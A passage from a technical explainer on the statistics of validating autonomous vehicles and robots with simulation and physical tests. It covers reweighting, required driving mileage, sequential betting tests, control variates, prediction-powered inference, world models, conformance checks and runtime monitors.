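Testers can also use weights to estimate from the same runs how often the system would fail under a different model. Each run's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. In the three-state example, suppose a million runs of 50 steps use a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, and testers want to estimate the failure rate for a = 0.04 and b = 0.2. A run that degrades on the first step and fails on the second gets weight 2 × 2 = 4. A run that stays in normal operation throughout gets (0.96/0.98)⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The weighted share of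 failures is about 31.7%, compared with 9.2% before weighting. Testers can repeat the calculation for every pair of values consistent with the vehicle records.

Unequal weights reduce the effective number of runs, which is usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². This equals the actual number if all the weights are the same. In this example, it is about 435,000 out of a million.

The effective number of runs after reweighting falls quickly as the new model diverges from the one simulated. Suppose each of 10,000 runs contains 50 sensor readings, each with a dropout probability of 0.05. Reweighting to a probability of 0.06 leaves about 9,000 effective runs, 0.08 leaves 3,900, and 0.10 leaves 770. Longer runs reduce the number further because each run's weight is a product over all its readings. With 500 readings per run, reweighting to 0.06 leaves about 3,500 effective runs. Reweighting these longer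 runs to 0.08 leaves fewer than 100 of the 10,000 with most of the weight, so testers should simulate the new model directly.

Reweighting the runs can't account for an event that the first model ruled out. If the chain has no direct jump from normal operation to failure, none of the million runs contains one, so they can't show the effect of adding that jump.

### How far a car would have to drive without any simulation

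Physical tests on the real system avoid model error, but they need an enormous amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation study, treats each mile as a test that passes or fails. It gets the 275 million miles mentioned earlier by applying the rule for clean samples with 95% confidence and the human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

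| What the driving should show | Fatalities | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no event during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Miles needed at 95% confidence, according to Kalra and Paddock. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.*

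The 275 million miles are a minimum because they must be driven without a fatality. A car twice as safe as a human driver would average 1.5 fatalities over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 fatalities, which is why the mileage in the second row is so much higher.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini making this point while defending the RAND argument. If developers change the software every few weeks, the miles come from many versions of the system and can't simply be added together.

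Driverless fleets now cover distances of this size. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in September 2026 that its safety analysis covered more than 270 million fully autonomous miles. By its own calculation, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The mileage is well beyond the 161 million miles the table gives for injuries. It doesn't show that the fatality rate is below the human one, because the 275 million miles in the table must be driven without any fatality, and Waymo's announcement gives no separate fatality rate. Waymo also collected these miles after releasing the cars, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked whether driving could establish safety before release.

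### Stopping when the results look good

Physical runs cost money, so testers want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence, but an ordinary 95% confidence bound isn't valid if they do. Suppose they want to show that a failure probability is below 10%. By the exact bound for a proportion, 29 runs are enough if none fails, 46 if one does, 61 if two do and 76 if three do. A system that fails 10% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of meeting each condition taken alone. But if testers start with 29 runs and move on to the next number whenever too many fail, the chance of meeting at least one condition by run 76 is about 10%. With no limit on the number of runs, they would eventually get a bound below 10% even for this system.

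Sequential methods let testers check the results after every run. Some treat the test as a bet against a supposed failure probability. To test a failure probability of 10%, testers start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.1 after each pass and by 0.1 after each failure. If the failure probability is exactly 10%, the bet is fair because the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the failure probability is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

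By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the stake reaches 20, testers can rule out failure probabilities of 10% or more with 95% confidence, no matter when or why they stop. This takes 32 runs without a failure, compared with 29 when the number of runs is fixed in advance, or 57 runs with one failure, compared with 46. Testers can also make similar bets against every possible failure probability and keep the values they can't rule out. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once. *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential testing to ranking robot policies.

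Simulators can help to choose the size of the bets. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine predictions from several simulators, with more weight on those that have best predicted the physical results so far. If the combined prediction has mean m and variance v, the bet against a supposed value μ₀ is

λ = (m − μ₀) / (v + (m − μ₀)²),

and each physical result y multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(y − μ₀). Testers fix λ before they see y, so the game is fair when μ₀ is the true mean, however bad the simulators are. A good simulator makes the interval shrink faster, while a bad one makes it wider than necessary but still valid. The proof does require the physical runs to be independent and to follow one unchanging distribution.

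Chen and Weng offer only synthetic examples, and their formula can set bets too high when failures are rare. If the simulators correctly predict a failure probability of 2%, the best bet against a probability of 10% multiplies the stake by about 1.09 after a pass and 0.2 after a failure. The formula gives a bet more than three times as large, which the method has to cap to keep the stake above zero. Even then, a single failure can lose nearly all of the stake. The interval stays valid, but testers may need many more runs to make up the loss.

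### Correcting simulated results with paired tests

Paired tests use simulation more directly. Let F be the result of a physical test, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and G the result of the same test case in simulation. Testers have n pairs and k further cases that they ran only in simulation. The simplest estimate of the real average is F̄, the mean of the physical results. But the paired cases may happen to be easier or harder than usual. If so, their simulated mean, Ḡ, will probably differ from the mean of the other simulated cases, Ḡ′. The control-variate estimator uses this difference to adjust the physical mean:

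μ̂ = F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′).

If both sets of cases come from the same distribution, Ḡ and Ḡ′ are equal on average, and the adjustment adds no bias for any fixed β. If the simulator overstates every distance by two metres, both means are two metres too high, so the error cancels.

The best β makes the variance as small as possible. The paired and unpaired cases are independent, so their variances add:

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]/n + β² Var(G)/k.

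Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G),

and substituting this value back gives

Var(μ̂) = Var(F)/n × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²],

where ρ is the correlation between physical and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25%, which is worth a third more physical tests. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%, which is worth about five times as many.

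*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this estimator to recorded drives that a simulator could reconstruct from sensor data, using 138 paired intersection events and 781 further simulated ones. For the nearest distance to another vehicle, the variance fell by 82.9%, and they calculate that physical tests alone would need 807 samples for the same precision. The estimated average moved from 10.6 to 9.6, and its standard error fell from about 1.0 to 0.4. This was close to the best possible result, because even a perfect simulator would only have made each simulated event as good as a physical one, giving the equivalent of 919 physical samples.

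The gain depends heavily on the correlation, which was 0.995 for that measurement. In a second experiment, a four-legged robot tried to follow speed commands, and the correlation between simulated and physical tracking errors was only 0.07. With 200 pairs and 400 further simulations, the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the physical result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate. They write that the same precision would otherwise have taken 38% more physical tests. They seem not to have counted the 50 pairs used for training, since the published variances imply a gain of only about 6% over using all 200 physical results directly.

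High correlations between simulated and physical results are harder to achieve for rare failures than for average distances. Suppose 1% of cases fail in reality and 1% in simulation, but the simulator reproduces only half of the real failures. The correlation is then about 0.49, so the variance falls by at most a quarter. If only 1 case in 1,000 fails, 138 physical tests have an 87% chance of containing no failure, in which case testers can't estimate β. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate averages and that safety may depend on rare extremes. In an experiment that compared two kinds of simulation, they measured how often the time to collision fell below one second. The correlation was about 0.43, so by the formula, their 565 pairs and 1,320 further simulations would reduce the variance by about 13%.

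### When the paired cases differ from deployment

Simulator errors cancel only if the paired cases represent the conditions of use. Suppose 20% of driving is on wet roads, and the simulator gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in all weather. The real probability is 1 in 1,000 on dry roads and 6 in 1,000 on wet ones, or 2 in 1,000 overall. If testers collect all their pairs on dry roads, the simulator appears to be correct, and the estimate is 1 in 1,000. More dry pairs would only narrow the interval around this wrong value.

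Test campaigns often have the opposite bias, because engineers prefer to collect interesting or dangerous cases. Luo and colleagues suggest treating this selection as a form of importance sampling. If testers know that they included wet roads four times as often as they occur in deployment, they can reduce the weight of those pairs to match. They can't do this if nobody recorded why each case was chosen, or if the dangerous conditions are missing altogether.

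### Prediction-powered inference

A smaller estimated variance doesn't guarantee that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. With few pairs, the estimated variance and correlation can be wrong. Badithela and colleagues tested control-variate intervals using one simulator in place of reality. They found that the share of intervals containing the true value could fall as they added simulated runs.

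Their own method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions. The prediction f is the simulated score for a test case, and Y is the physical score. The estimate is

μ̂ = mean of (Y − f) over the pairs + mean of f over all simulated cases.

The first term, the rectifier, estimates the simulator's average error and corrects for it. SureSim then computes a confidence interval with a betting method like the one above. The interval is valid for any number of trials, provided all the cases are independent and come from the distribution of interest.

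This is the control-variate estimator with β fixed at k/(k + n), which is close to 1 when there are many simulations. Because β is fixed, it stays the same even when the simulator is poor. If physical and simulated scores have the same variance, simulation makes the estimate more precise only when their correlation is above 0.5, and less precise when it is below 0.5.

The experiments with a real robot arm fit this. The arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and similar objects, and each trial received a score between 0 and 1. Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials to compare the width of SureSim's 90% intervals with the width of intervals from physical trials alone.

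| Test | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 700 further simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation wouldn't have helped much, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely testers can know the simulator's error.

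Some of the missing correlation comes from chance in the runs. A robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that some simulators also give different results when testers repeat a test. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each physical run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a two-stage version of the same estimator, with separate intervals for the rectifier and the simulated average. It builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, a reconstruction technique.

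The robot experiments don't fully meet the condition that all cases come from the same distribution. The physical trials used about 120 objects, while most of the additional simulated objects came from a separate online collection. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were easier to grasp than the real objects, the estimate would be too high and the rectifier wouldn't correct it.

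Paired tests have a more basic limitation for very rare failures. The real failure probability can't exceed the simulated one plus the probability of a false pass, a case that passes in simulation but fails physically. If 3,000 pairs contain no false pass, the rule for clean samples shows only that the probability of a false pass is at most 0.001. Testers could get the same bound from 3,000 clean physical runs without a simulator. To support a claim about fatalities in this way, a manufacturer would need about 275 million paired miles without a false pass, unless it could justify another assumption about how often false passes occur.

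### Testing policies inside learned world models

Building a physics simulator for each new scene takes a lot of work. Testers can instead use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. They start from a photograph, and the model generates the rest of the run. A human or another AI model then judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

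Developers often want to use these models to decide which of several policies is best, so *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between real and predicted success rates as its main measure of quality. This correlation can be perfect even when every predicted rate is wrong. If three policies really succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of runs and the model predicts 30%, 35% and 40%, it ranks them correctly but triples the best policy's failure rate, from 20% to 60%.

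The evidence that world models rank policies correctly is fairly strong. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies in 90 matched sessions and found a correlation of 0.983. It also reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0.002. This metric takes each policy's largest difference in real success rate from any policy that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and averages these differences across policies. Any misranked policies were therefore almost equally good. In this test, the world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy couldn't react to mistakes in the generated video. Such reactions are one way errors accumulate over a run.

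*PrimeSim* (2026) let the policies react, and its world model ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator did. Its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average and by at most seven. A second world model's success rates also correlated highly with the simulator's (0.91), but they were 12 to 18 points too low for the three best policies. For the best policy, that meant a failure rate of about 33% instead of the simulator's 15%. These results don't show how well either world model matches a real robot, because the test compared them with a simulator.

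The absolute success rates that a simulator predicts can be too high or too low. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that predicted and real success rates correlated strongly in paired tests of eight versions of a policy, but the predicted rates were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested predicted rates that were too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) attributes part of this kind of overestimation to world models that show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. Additional training reduced the average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The remaining overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points.

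A model that wrongly predicts successful grasps is especially bad for safety testing because it makes failures easy to miss. *WorldFailBench* (2026) examined whether seven world models reproduce the ways in which policies fail. The model with the highest correlation for overall success rates, 0.597, reached only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. The predicted frequencies of particular kinds of failure were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. An engineer who used these predictions to decide what to fix could easily work on the wrong problem.

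Small physical samples make some of these comparisons less certain than they look. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials, and by about ten points after 100. *Persistent Robot World Models* used only five real runs for each task and policy. High correlations are also easier to reach when the policies differ greatly. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 with a conventional simulator, but it compared versions of one policy saved at different stages of training. The policies in *PrimeSim* ranged from 29% to 85% success. None of these results shows that a world model could distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000.

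A world model with the wrong absolute success rates can still be useful if testers correct it with paired physical tests. To know whether it is, they need to measure how well simulated and physical results for a single policy correlate across test cases, because control variates and prediction-powered inference depend on that correlation. The world-model studies mostly compare average success rates across policies instead. A model that predicts every policy's average exactly would rank the policies perfectly, but its results would add nothing to the physical tests if it predicted failures in the wrong cases.

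## Checking whether the model holds where the system is deployed

A worst-case bound applies to a vehicle on a public road only if the vehicle's real behaviour belongs to the set of models used to compute the bound. In the three-state example, the upper bound of 20% came from intervals for a and b based on the vehicle records. If the company moves the vehicle to a foggier city, a and b may lie outside those intervals, and the failure probability could be well above 20%. The company therefore needs data from the new city to support the claim that a and b still lie within those intervals.

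A modest amount of new data may not be enough to tell whether the model still holds, even if nothing has changed. Suppose testers in the new city record 20 degradations in 1,000 steps of normal driving and two failures in 20 spells of degraded perception, the same proportions as before. With flat priors, the probability that a lies in its old interval, 0.016 to 0.025, is about 69%. The probability that b lies in its old interval, 0.044 to 0.188, is about 72%. The two posteriors are independent, so the probability that both values lie in their old intervals is the product, about 50%.

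The vehicle can also be safe with a or b outside its interval. For example, a value of a below 0.016 would make it safer. Calculating the failure probability directly from the same posterior gives about an 87% chance that it is below 20%. Checking the intervals is a stricter test, but if a and b do fall within them, every bound that engineers have calculated from those intervals applies to the vehicle, including bounds for other requirements.

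### A safety bound with a check attached

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine the two claims for systems that estimate their state from camera images. They assume the controller and the physics are known and deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in perception.

The method divides the possible states into tiles, samples the perception software's estimates in each tile, and counts how often each estimate occurs. It then builds an interval MDP using exact confidence intervals around these frequencies. Because a tile contains many exact states, one action can lead from it to several other tiles, and the model includes all of these transitions. A model checker then computes 1 − β, the lowest probability of meeting the requirement.

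For a new environment, they collect fresh estimates and update a Dirichlet distribution for each tile, starting from a flat prior. They draw many sets of probabilities from each tile's posterior and record the share that lies inside that tile's intervals. This share is the tile's conformance confidence. They then combine the confidences of all the tiles into a single number for the system, 1 − γ. The result is a nested guarantee:

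Pr_M [ Pr_τ(τ satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ,

where M is a model drawn from the posterior, τ is a run of that model and φ is the requirement. In words, after the new data there is a probability of at least 1 − γ that the system is one that meets its requirement in at least a share 1 − β of runs.

Only the version above follows from the Dirichlet calculation. The published theorem differs from that version in two ways. Its inner probability refers to the original system, although the proof uses the new one. Its outer probability is over possible validation datasets, whereas the calculation gives a probability over models after one dataset.

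The bound holds if the new system's probabilities lie inside the intervals, so this guarantee doesn't depend on how well the intervals described the old environment. Choosing a smaller permitted error α when computing the intervals makes them wider. This raises the conformance confidence, because wider intervals are more likely to contain the new system, but it lowers the verified success probability, because they also admit worse models.

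### The waypoint study

In the main experiment, a simulated agent crosses a 12-by-12-unit square towards a waypoint at (10, 10). The agent succeeds if it comes within two units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. It has access to its own position but only noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 sampled estimates in each.

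| Result | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success probability | Start at (0, 0), α = 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Verified success probability | Start at (7.5, 7.5), α = 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Verified success probability | Comparison with shifted environments, α not stated | 0.58 |
| Conformance confidence | Four datasets from the unchanged environment | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Conformance confidence | Ten environments with estimates offset by 2.45 to 3.00 | 0 |

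The conformance confidences of 0.65 to 0.78 belong with the 0.58. They come from a different comparison than the 0.69, so they don't combine with it into one guarantee. A further test of tile sizes gives a verified success probability of 0.9998 for the same tile size and α as the 0.69, but the text doesn't state the starting point. It also describes the training noise in two ways, which may explain some of these differences.

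The check separated the unchanged environments from the shifted ones perfectly, but the shifts were large. Even the smallest offset, 2.45, is more than the two-unit radius that counts as reaching the waypoint. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% interval for its observed success rate lay entirely below 0.58. They left out smaller shifts because they could not label them conclusively. In the ten shifted environments that remained, the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs, so a tester who only counted successes would also have noticed the change. The experiment has no case where a shift raises the failure rate from, for example, 1% to 5%, which is where a check like this would be most useful.

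Counting successes also gives a much stronger guarantee here. All 1,000 runs in each unchanged dataset succeeded, which shows with 99% confidence that the success probability is at least 99.5%. The interval MDP guarantees a success probability of only 58% for the same environment. One reason is that only about a fifth of its transitions matched transitions of the real system, so it allows far more behavior than the agent ever shows.

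The method makes more sense where testers can't yet let the system run. For example, an engineer could drive a car by hand through a new city, record its true position along with the perception software's estimates, and compare these with the intervals before the software takes control.

In another experiment, a car has to climb a hill, and a neural network estimates its position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues verified a success probability of 0.9991, but the two starting states they reported were close to the goal and near top speed. In this experiment, they checked conformance only in an unchanged environment.

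### Conformance in every state

The nested guarantee requires the new system's probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every tile, but Peper and colleagues use the median of the tiles' confidences in their experiments. They explain that some tiles have only a few data points, which would make the minimum too low to be informative. But with a median of 0.78, nearly half the tiles could have a confidence of zero, including those next to the barriers. The calculation also leaves out tiles that the validation runs never visited.

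They present the theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative method, the minimum, but even the minimum can overstate the probability that all the tiles conform. Each tile has its own posterior, and if these are independent, the joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. With 576 tiles at 0.99 each, the minimum is 0.99 but the joint probability is about 0.003. A joint probability of 0.95 would need about 0.9999 in every tile. In the waypoint study, even if the runs had visited only 100 tiles, at least 50 of them would have had a confidence of 0.78 or less, so the joint probability would have been below 1 in 100,000.

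The original intervals have a similar problem. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within one tile but not among the tiles, while the proof in the appendix assumes that all the intervals are correct at once with confidence 1 − α. At α = 0.05, an average of up to 29 of the 576 tiles could have at least one wrong interval. The actual number is probably lower, because exact intervals are generally wrong less often than α allows. Dividing α among the tiles as well would fix this but make the intervals moderately wider. In the hill-climbing experiment, with 1,008 tiles and 11 possible estimates, Hoeffding's formula suggests that they would become about 1.5 times as wide.

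The low joint probability is harder to fix, but testers don't need evidence about every tile. They could replace a poorly covered tile's intervals with the full range from 0 to 1, so that the tile conforms automatically, and rerun the model checker. If the system rarely reaches that tile, the safety bound will hardly change. If the bound becomes much weaker, the testers know where to collect more data. Peper and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, concentrating validation on the states that matter most for the safety calculation.

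Checking the probabilities also doesn't test the model's structure. The model draws a fresh disturbance at every step, but fog or glare usually persists from one step to the next. In the three-state example, a conformance check on a and b alone would have passed the vehicle whose degraded perception could persist, even though that vehicle's failure probability was above the worst-case bound.

### Bounding the gap state by state

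Engineers can measure how far a model is from something more realistic and enlarge an existing set to match, instead of asking whether the deployed system fits inside it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. For each state x and control input u, the simulation-gap function γ(x, u) is an upper limit on the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state.

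To find the bound γ(x, u), they choose sample states so that every state is within a small distance ε of a sample. From each sample, they run the simulator many times for one step with every possible input and average the results. They then fit a simple function that lies above all the observed differences between the model and these averages, with a margin for the error in the averages. They use Lipschitz constants for the model, the simulator and the fitted function to extend the bound to the states between the samples. A controller that allows for errors up to γ(x, u) should then also work in the simulator.

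The method assumes a finite set of inputs and a known limit on the variance of the simulator's results. In practice, Sangeerth and colleagues estimate both the variance limit and the Lipschitz constants from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

The method was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller built on the earlier gap function, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, so its collision rate from that point is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

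The stated guarantee is weaker evidence than these runs. It is 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for a pendulum, and it applies to the average path, which can pass safely between two obstacles even if individual runs hit one or the other. With the published variance limits, margins and number of runs, the formula for the confidence level gives about 57% for the robot, not 95.95%, so at least one of those values is probably a misprint. The proof also calculates the error probability for one state and input at a time, then treats it as covering all of them at once, much like the missing correction across tiles. The published limit on the position error is about 0.11 units per step, but the robot can move at most 0.01 units per step, so no controller could prevent a collision if errors that large always pushed the robot towards an obstacle.

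These gap functions compare a model with a simulator, so an engineer can use them to learn about the deployed robot only if the simulator is accurate. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that it is, and leave measurements on real systems to future work. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), which represents the gap with a neural network, also leaves them to future work. Extending the method to a physical robot would be difficult because testers would have to return the robot to the same state a thousand times for each input.

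### Comparing whole runs

Conformance testing avoids this problem by comparing complete runs from paired tests. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) calls two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if, given the same inputs, their trajectories stay within a distance ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

A safety margin then carries over from one system to the other. Suppose a simulated car stays at least 3 metres from a parked truck in 99% of runs, and in 95% of paired runs the simulated and real cars stay within 1.2 metres of each other. The real car then stays at least 1.8 metres from the truck in at least 94% of runs. The margin shrinks by ε, here 1.2 metres, and the two failure probabilities, 1% and 5%, add up. The same argument works for any requirement with a numerical score, provided similar trajectories have similar scores.

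Qin and colleagues estimate ε with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a limit for the next one. Testers measure the largest distance between the trajectories in each of n pairs and sort these distances from smallest to largest. The limit is the distance in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the next pair comes from the same distribution, its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds for any distribution. For 50 pairs and δ = 0.05, the limit is the 49th distance.

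The 95% is an average over all the sets of 50 pairs that testers might have collected. The limit from any one set may cover fewer future runs, with about a 5% chance that it covers less than 91% of them. Testers also need many pairs when δ is small. For δ = 0.001 they need at least 999, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Conformance testing therefore needs about as much physical data for rare failures as other uses of paired tests.

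Chance can make an accurate simulator look inaccurate. If a real car and a perfect simulator both respond to random gusts of wind, their paths will differ whenever the gusts do. Qin and colleagues point out that two systems with identical distributions can fail their test. They consider this an advantage, since a distance in metres is easier to interpret than a distance between distributions. It is a drawback for estimating a failure probability, because systems with identical distributions have identical failure probabilities. With as much variation as Fremont and colleagues saw within a single case on the track, no useful margin would remain after transferring a result from the simulator to the real system.

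The result also holds only for the inputs in the test. An attacker or an unpredictable user might choose other inputs, so Qin and colleagues propose a stricter definition that covers the worst input. They test a grid of inputs and estimate how fast the distance can change between grid points. They base this estimate on randomly sampled pairs of inputs, so the resulting bound holds for most pairs but may miss the steepest change.

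### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction has many other uses in autonomous systems, such as drawing a region around a pedestrian's predicted position that should contain the real one 95% of the time. All of them rely on the calibration data resembling the data in use. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a case where the two differ. A spacecraft estimates the position and orientation of another object from images, but reliable labels exist only for synthetic images. The network makes larger errors on real images, so regions calibrated on synthetic ones are too small. The regions still look reasonable, so the problem isn't visible in the output.

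Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited difference between calibration and deployment data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict during a run whether a group of drones will meet its requirement. The method calibrates the predictions in a simulator and assumes a maximum statistical distance between simulated and real trajectories. For example, if the total variation distance is at most 0.03, a limit that covers 98% of simulated runs covers at least 95% of real ones.

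For long runs, the correction may be too large to be useful. An error of 0.001 per step can produce a total variation distance of up to 0.095 between 100-step trajectories. To cover 95% of the real runs, the limit would then have to cover more than 100% of the simulated ones, which no finite limit can do. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the true distance is often not known exactly, and treat its assumed maximum as a setting that makes the predictions more or less cautious. A tester who sets this maximum to 0.03 without measuring anything is assuming, not checking, that the model is that close to the real system.

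In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) address changes in the surroundings of a robot that plans its path with conformal regions. They generate synthetic data with a diffusion model, a type of neural network, and use the robust correction to account for the difference between the synthetic and real data. The plans were safe under several kinds of shift in a simulator. The guarantee still assumes a limit on that difference, so the assumption is now about the generative model rather than the simulator.

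### Certifying with data from deployment

Testers who can collect enough runs in the deployment environment don't need to relate that environment to a model. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies a controller by running it from N starting states drawn from the deployment distribution. If k of the runs are unsafe, the safety probability has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The 5% point of this distribution is exactly the one-sided 95% lower bound for a proportion, so 3,000 runs without a failure again show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. The certificate doesn't depend on a simulator, but testers have to run the untested controller 3,000 times in the deployment environment.

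*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid those risky runs. Developers run a safe older policy on the real system and use its recorded runs to test a new policy trained in simulation. They weight each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the older one to take the actions that led to it. Both policies act in the same real environment, so the unknown transition probabilities cancel out of the weights. Developers then use a betting test, like the one for physical runs, to decide whether the new policy is safe enough to deploy. The test remains valid over an unlimited series of policy updates, and a bad simulator only increases the amount of real data it requires.

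That amount can be very large, because the weights multiply over a run. If the new policy takes an action 90% of the time and the old one took it 50% of the time, each such step multiplies the weight by 1.8, and ten of them multiply it by about 360. If the old policy never takes an action that the new one relies on, the records contain no evidence about that action. The method therefore suits small changes to a policy that already behaves somewhat randomly, but is of little help with a new emergency manoeuvre.

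### Monitoring the assumptions during use

A model that was right at release can become wrong when the weather changes or a sensor ages. A runtime monitor keeps comparing the model with operating data and raises an alarm when they no longer agree, so the operator can withdraw the guarantee.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, monitor proofs that require the expected value of a function of the system's state to fall by at least a set amount at each step. In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units per step. The proof assumes that the robot slips backwards with probability 0.25 and otherwise moves forwards, so its distance from the target should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The robot may slip more often on a hill between 7 and 3 units from the target.

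A single slip is not enough evidence to raise an alarm, so this monitor, too, uses a betting test. It raises an alarm when its imaginary stake, which starts at 1, reaches 1/δ. The chance of a false alarm is then at most δ, however long the robot runs.

The alarm comes sooner when the model is more wrong. If the slip probability on the hill were 0.5 throughout, the best bets would raise the stake to 20, the alarm threshold for δ = 0.05, after about 22 steps. If it were 0.3, they would take about 470. A real monitor takes longer because it has to learn how much to bet. Giacobbe and colleagues found that giving more weight to recent observations and nearby states helped the monitor detect violations confined to one area, such as the hill.

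An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger. With a slip probability of 0.3, the robot still moves towards its target, but more slowly than the proof requires. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress the same point in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, which describes a similar monitor for barrier certificates learned from data. Its alarm means the data no longer support the certificate, not that the system is about to become unsafe. When linked to a predefined intervention, the monitor reduced the number of unsafe runs of a robot policy that works from images and instructions, and it added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

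The monitor in that study restarts with each run, so its false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. With a 5% limit, a thousand runs could produce 50 false alarms. Developers can adjust the threshold during a run to catch problems earlier, in exchange for more false alarms. Neither study's guarantee limits the chance of a missed violation, so a run without an alarm is weak evidence that the model is right, especially if the run is short.

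Some assumptions are also much safer to monitor than others. In the three-state example, the worst-case bound assumes that a is at most 0.025 and b at most 0.188. If a were actually 0.05, twice its limit, a monitor that bets against that limit would reach a stake of 20 after about 300 steps of normal driving, which include about 15 spells of degraded perception. One or two of those spells would end in failure if b were still 0.1. If b were actually 0.376, twice its limit, a monitor for b would need about 31 spells to reach the same stake, and about 12 of them would end in failure, enough to make the problem obvious without a statistical test.

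For an assumption like the one about b, operators need earlier signs of trouble. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several that can show shrinking safety margins before anything fails, including repeated replanning, rising uncertainty and more frequent use of safety filters. Engineers could slow the vehicle down as a precaution when such signs appear, but they would need to know how the signs relate to b to calculate a new failure probability.

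The same framework recommends stating five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm. In the three-state example, the deadline is the hardest to meet because a run lasts 50 steps and the monitor for *a* needs about 300 steps. The monitor therefore can't protect the vehicle that triggers it. The operator would have to pool data from vehicles in similar conditions and be able to restrict all of them when the alarm sounds. Each vehicle also needs its own local protection, because the central monitor can fail or lose contact with it.

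## How simulation evidence is judged in safety assessments

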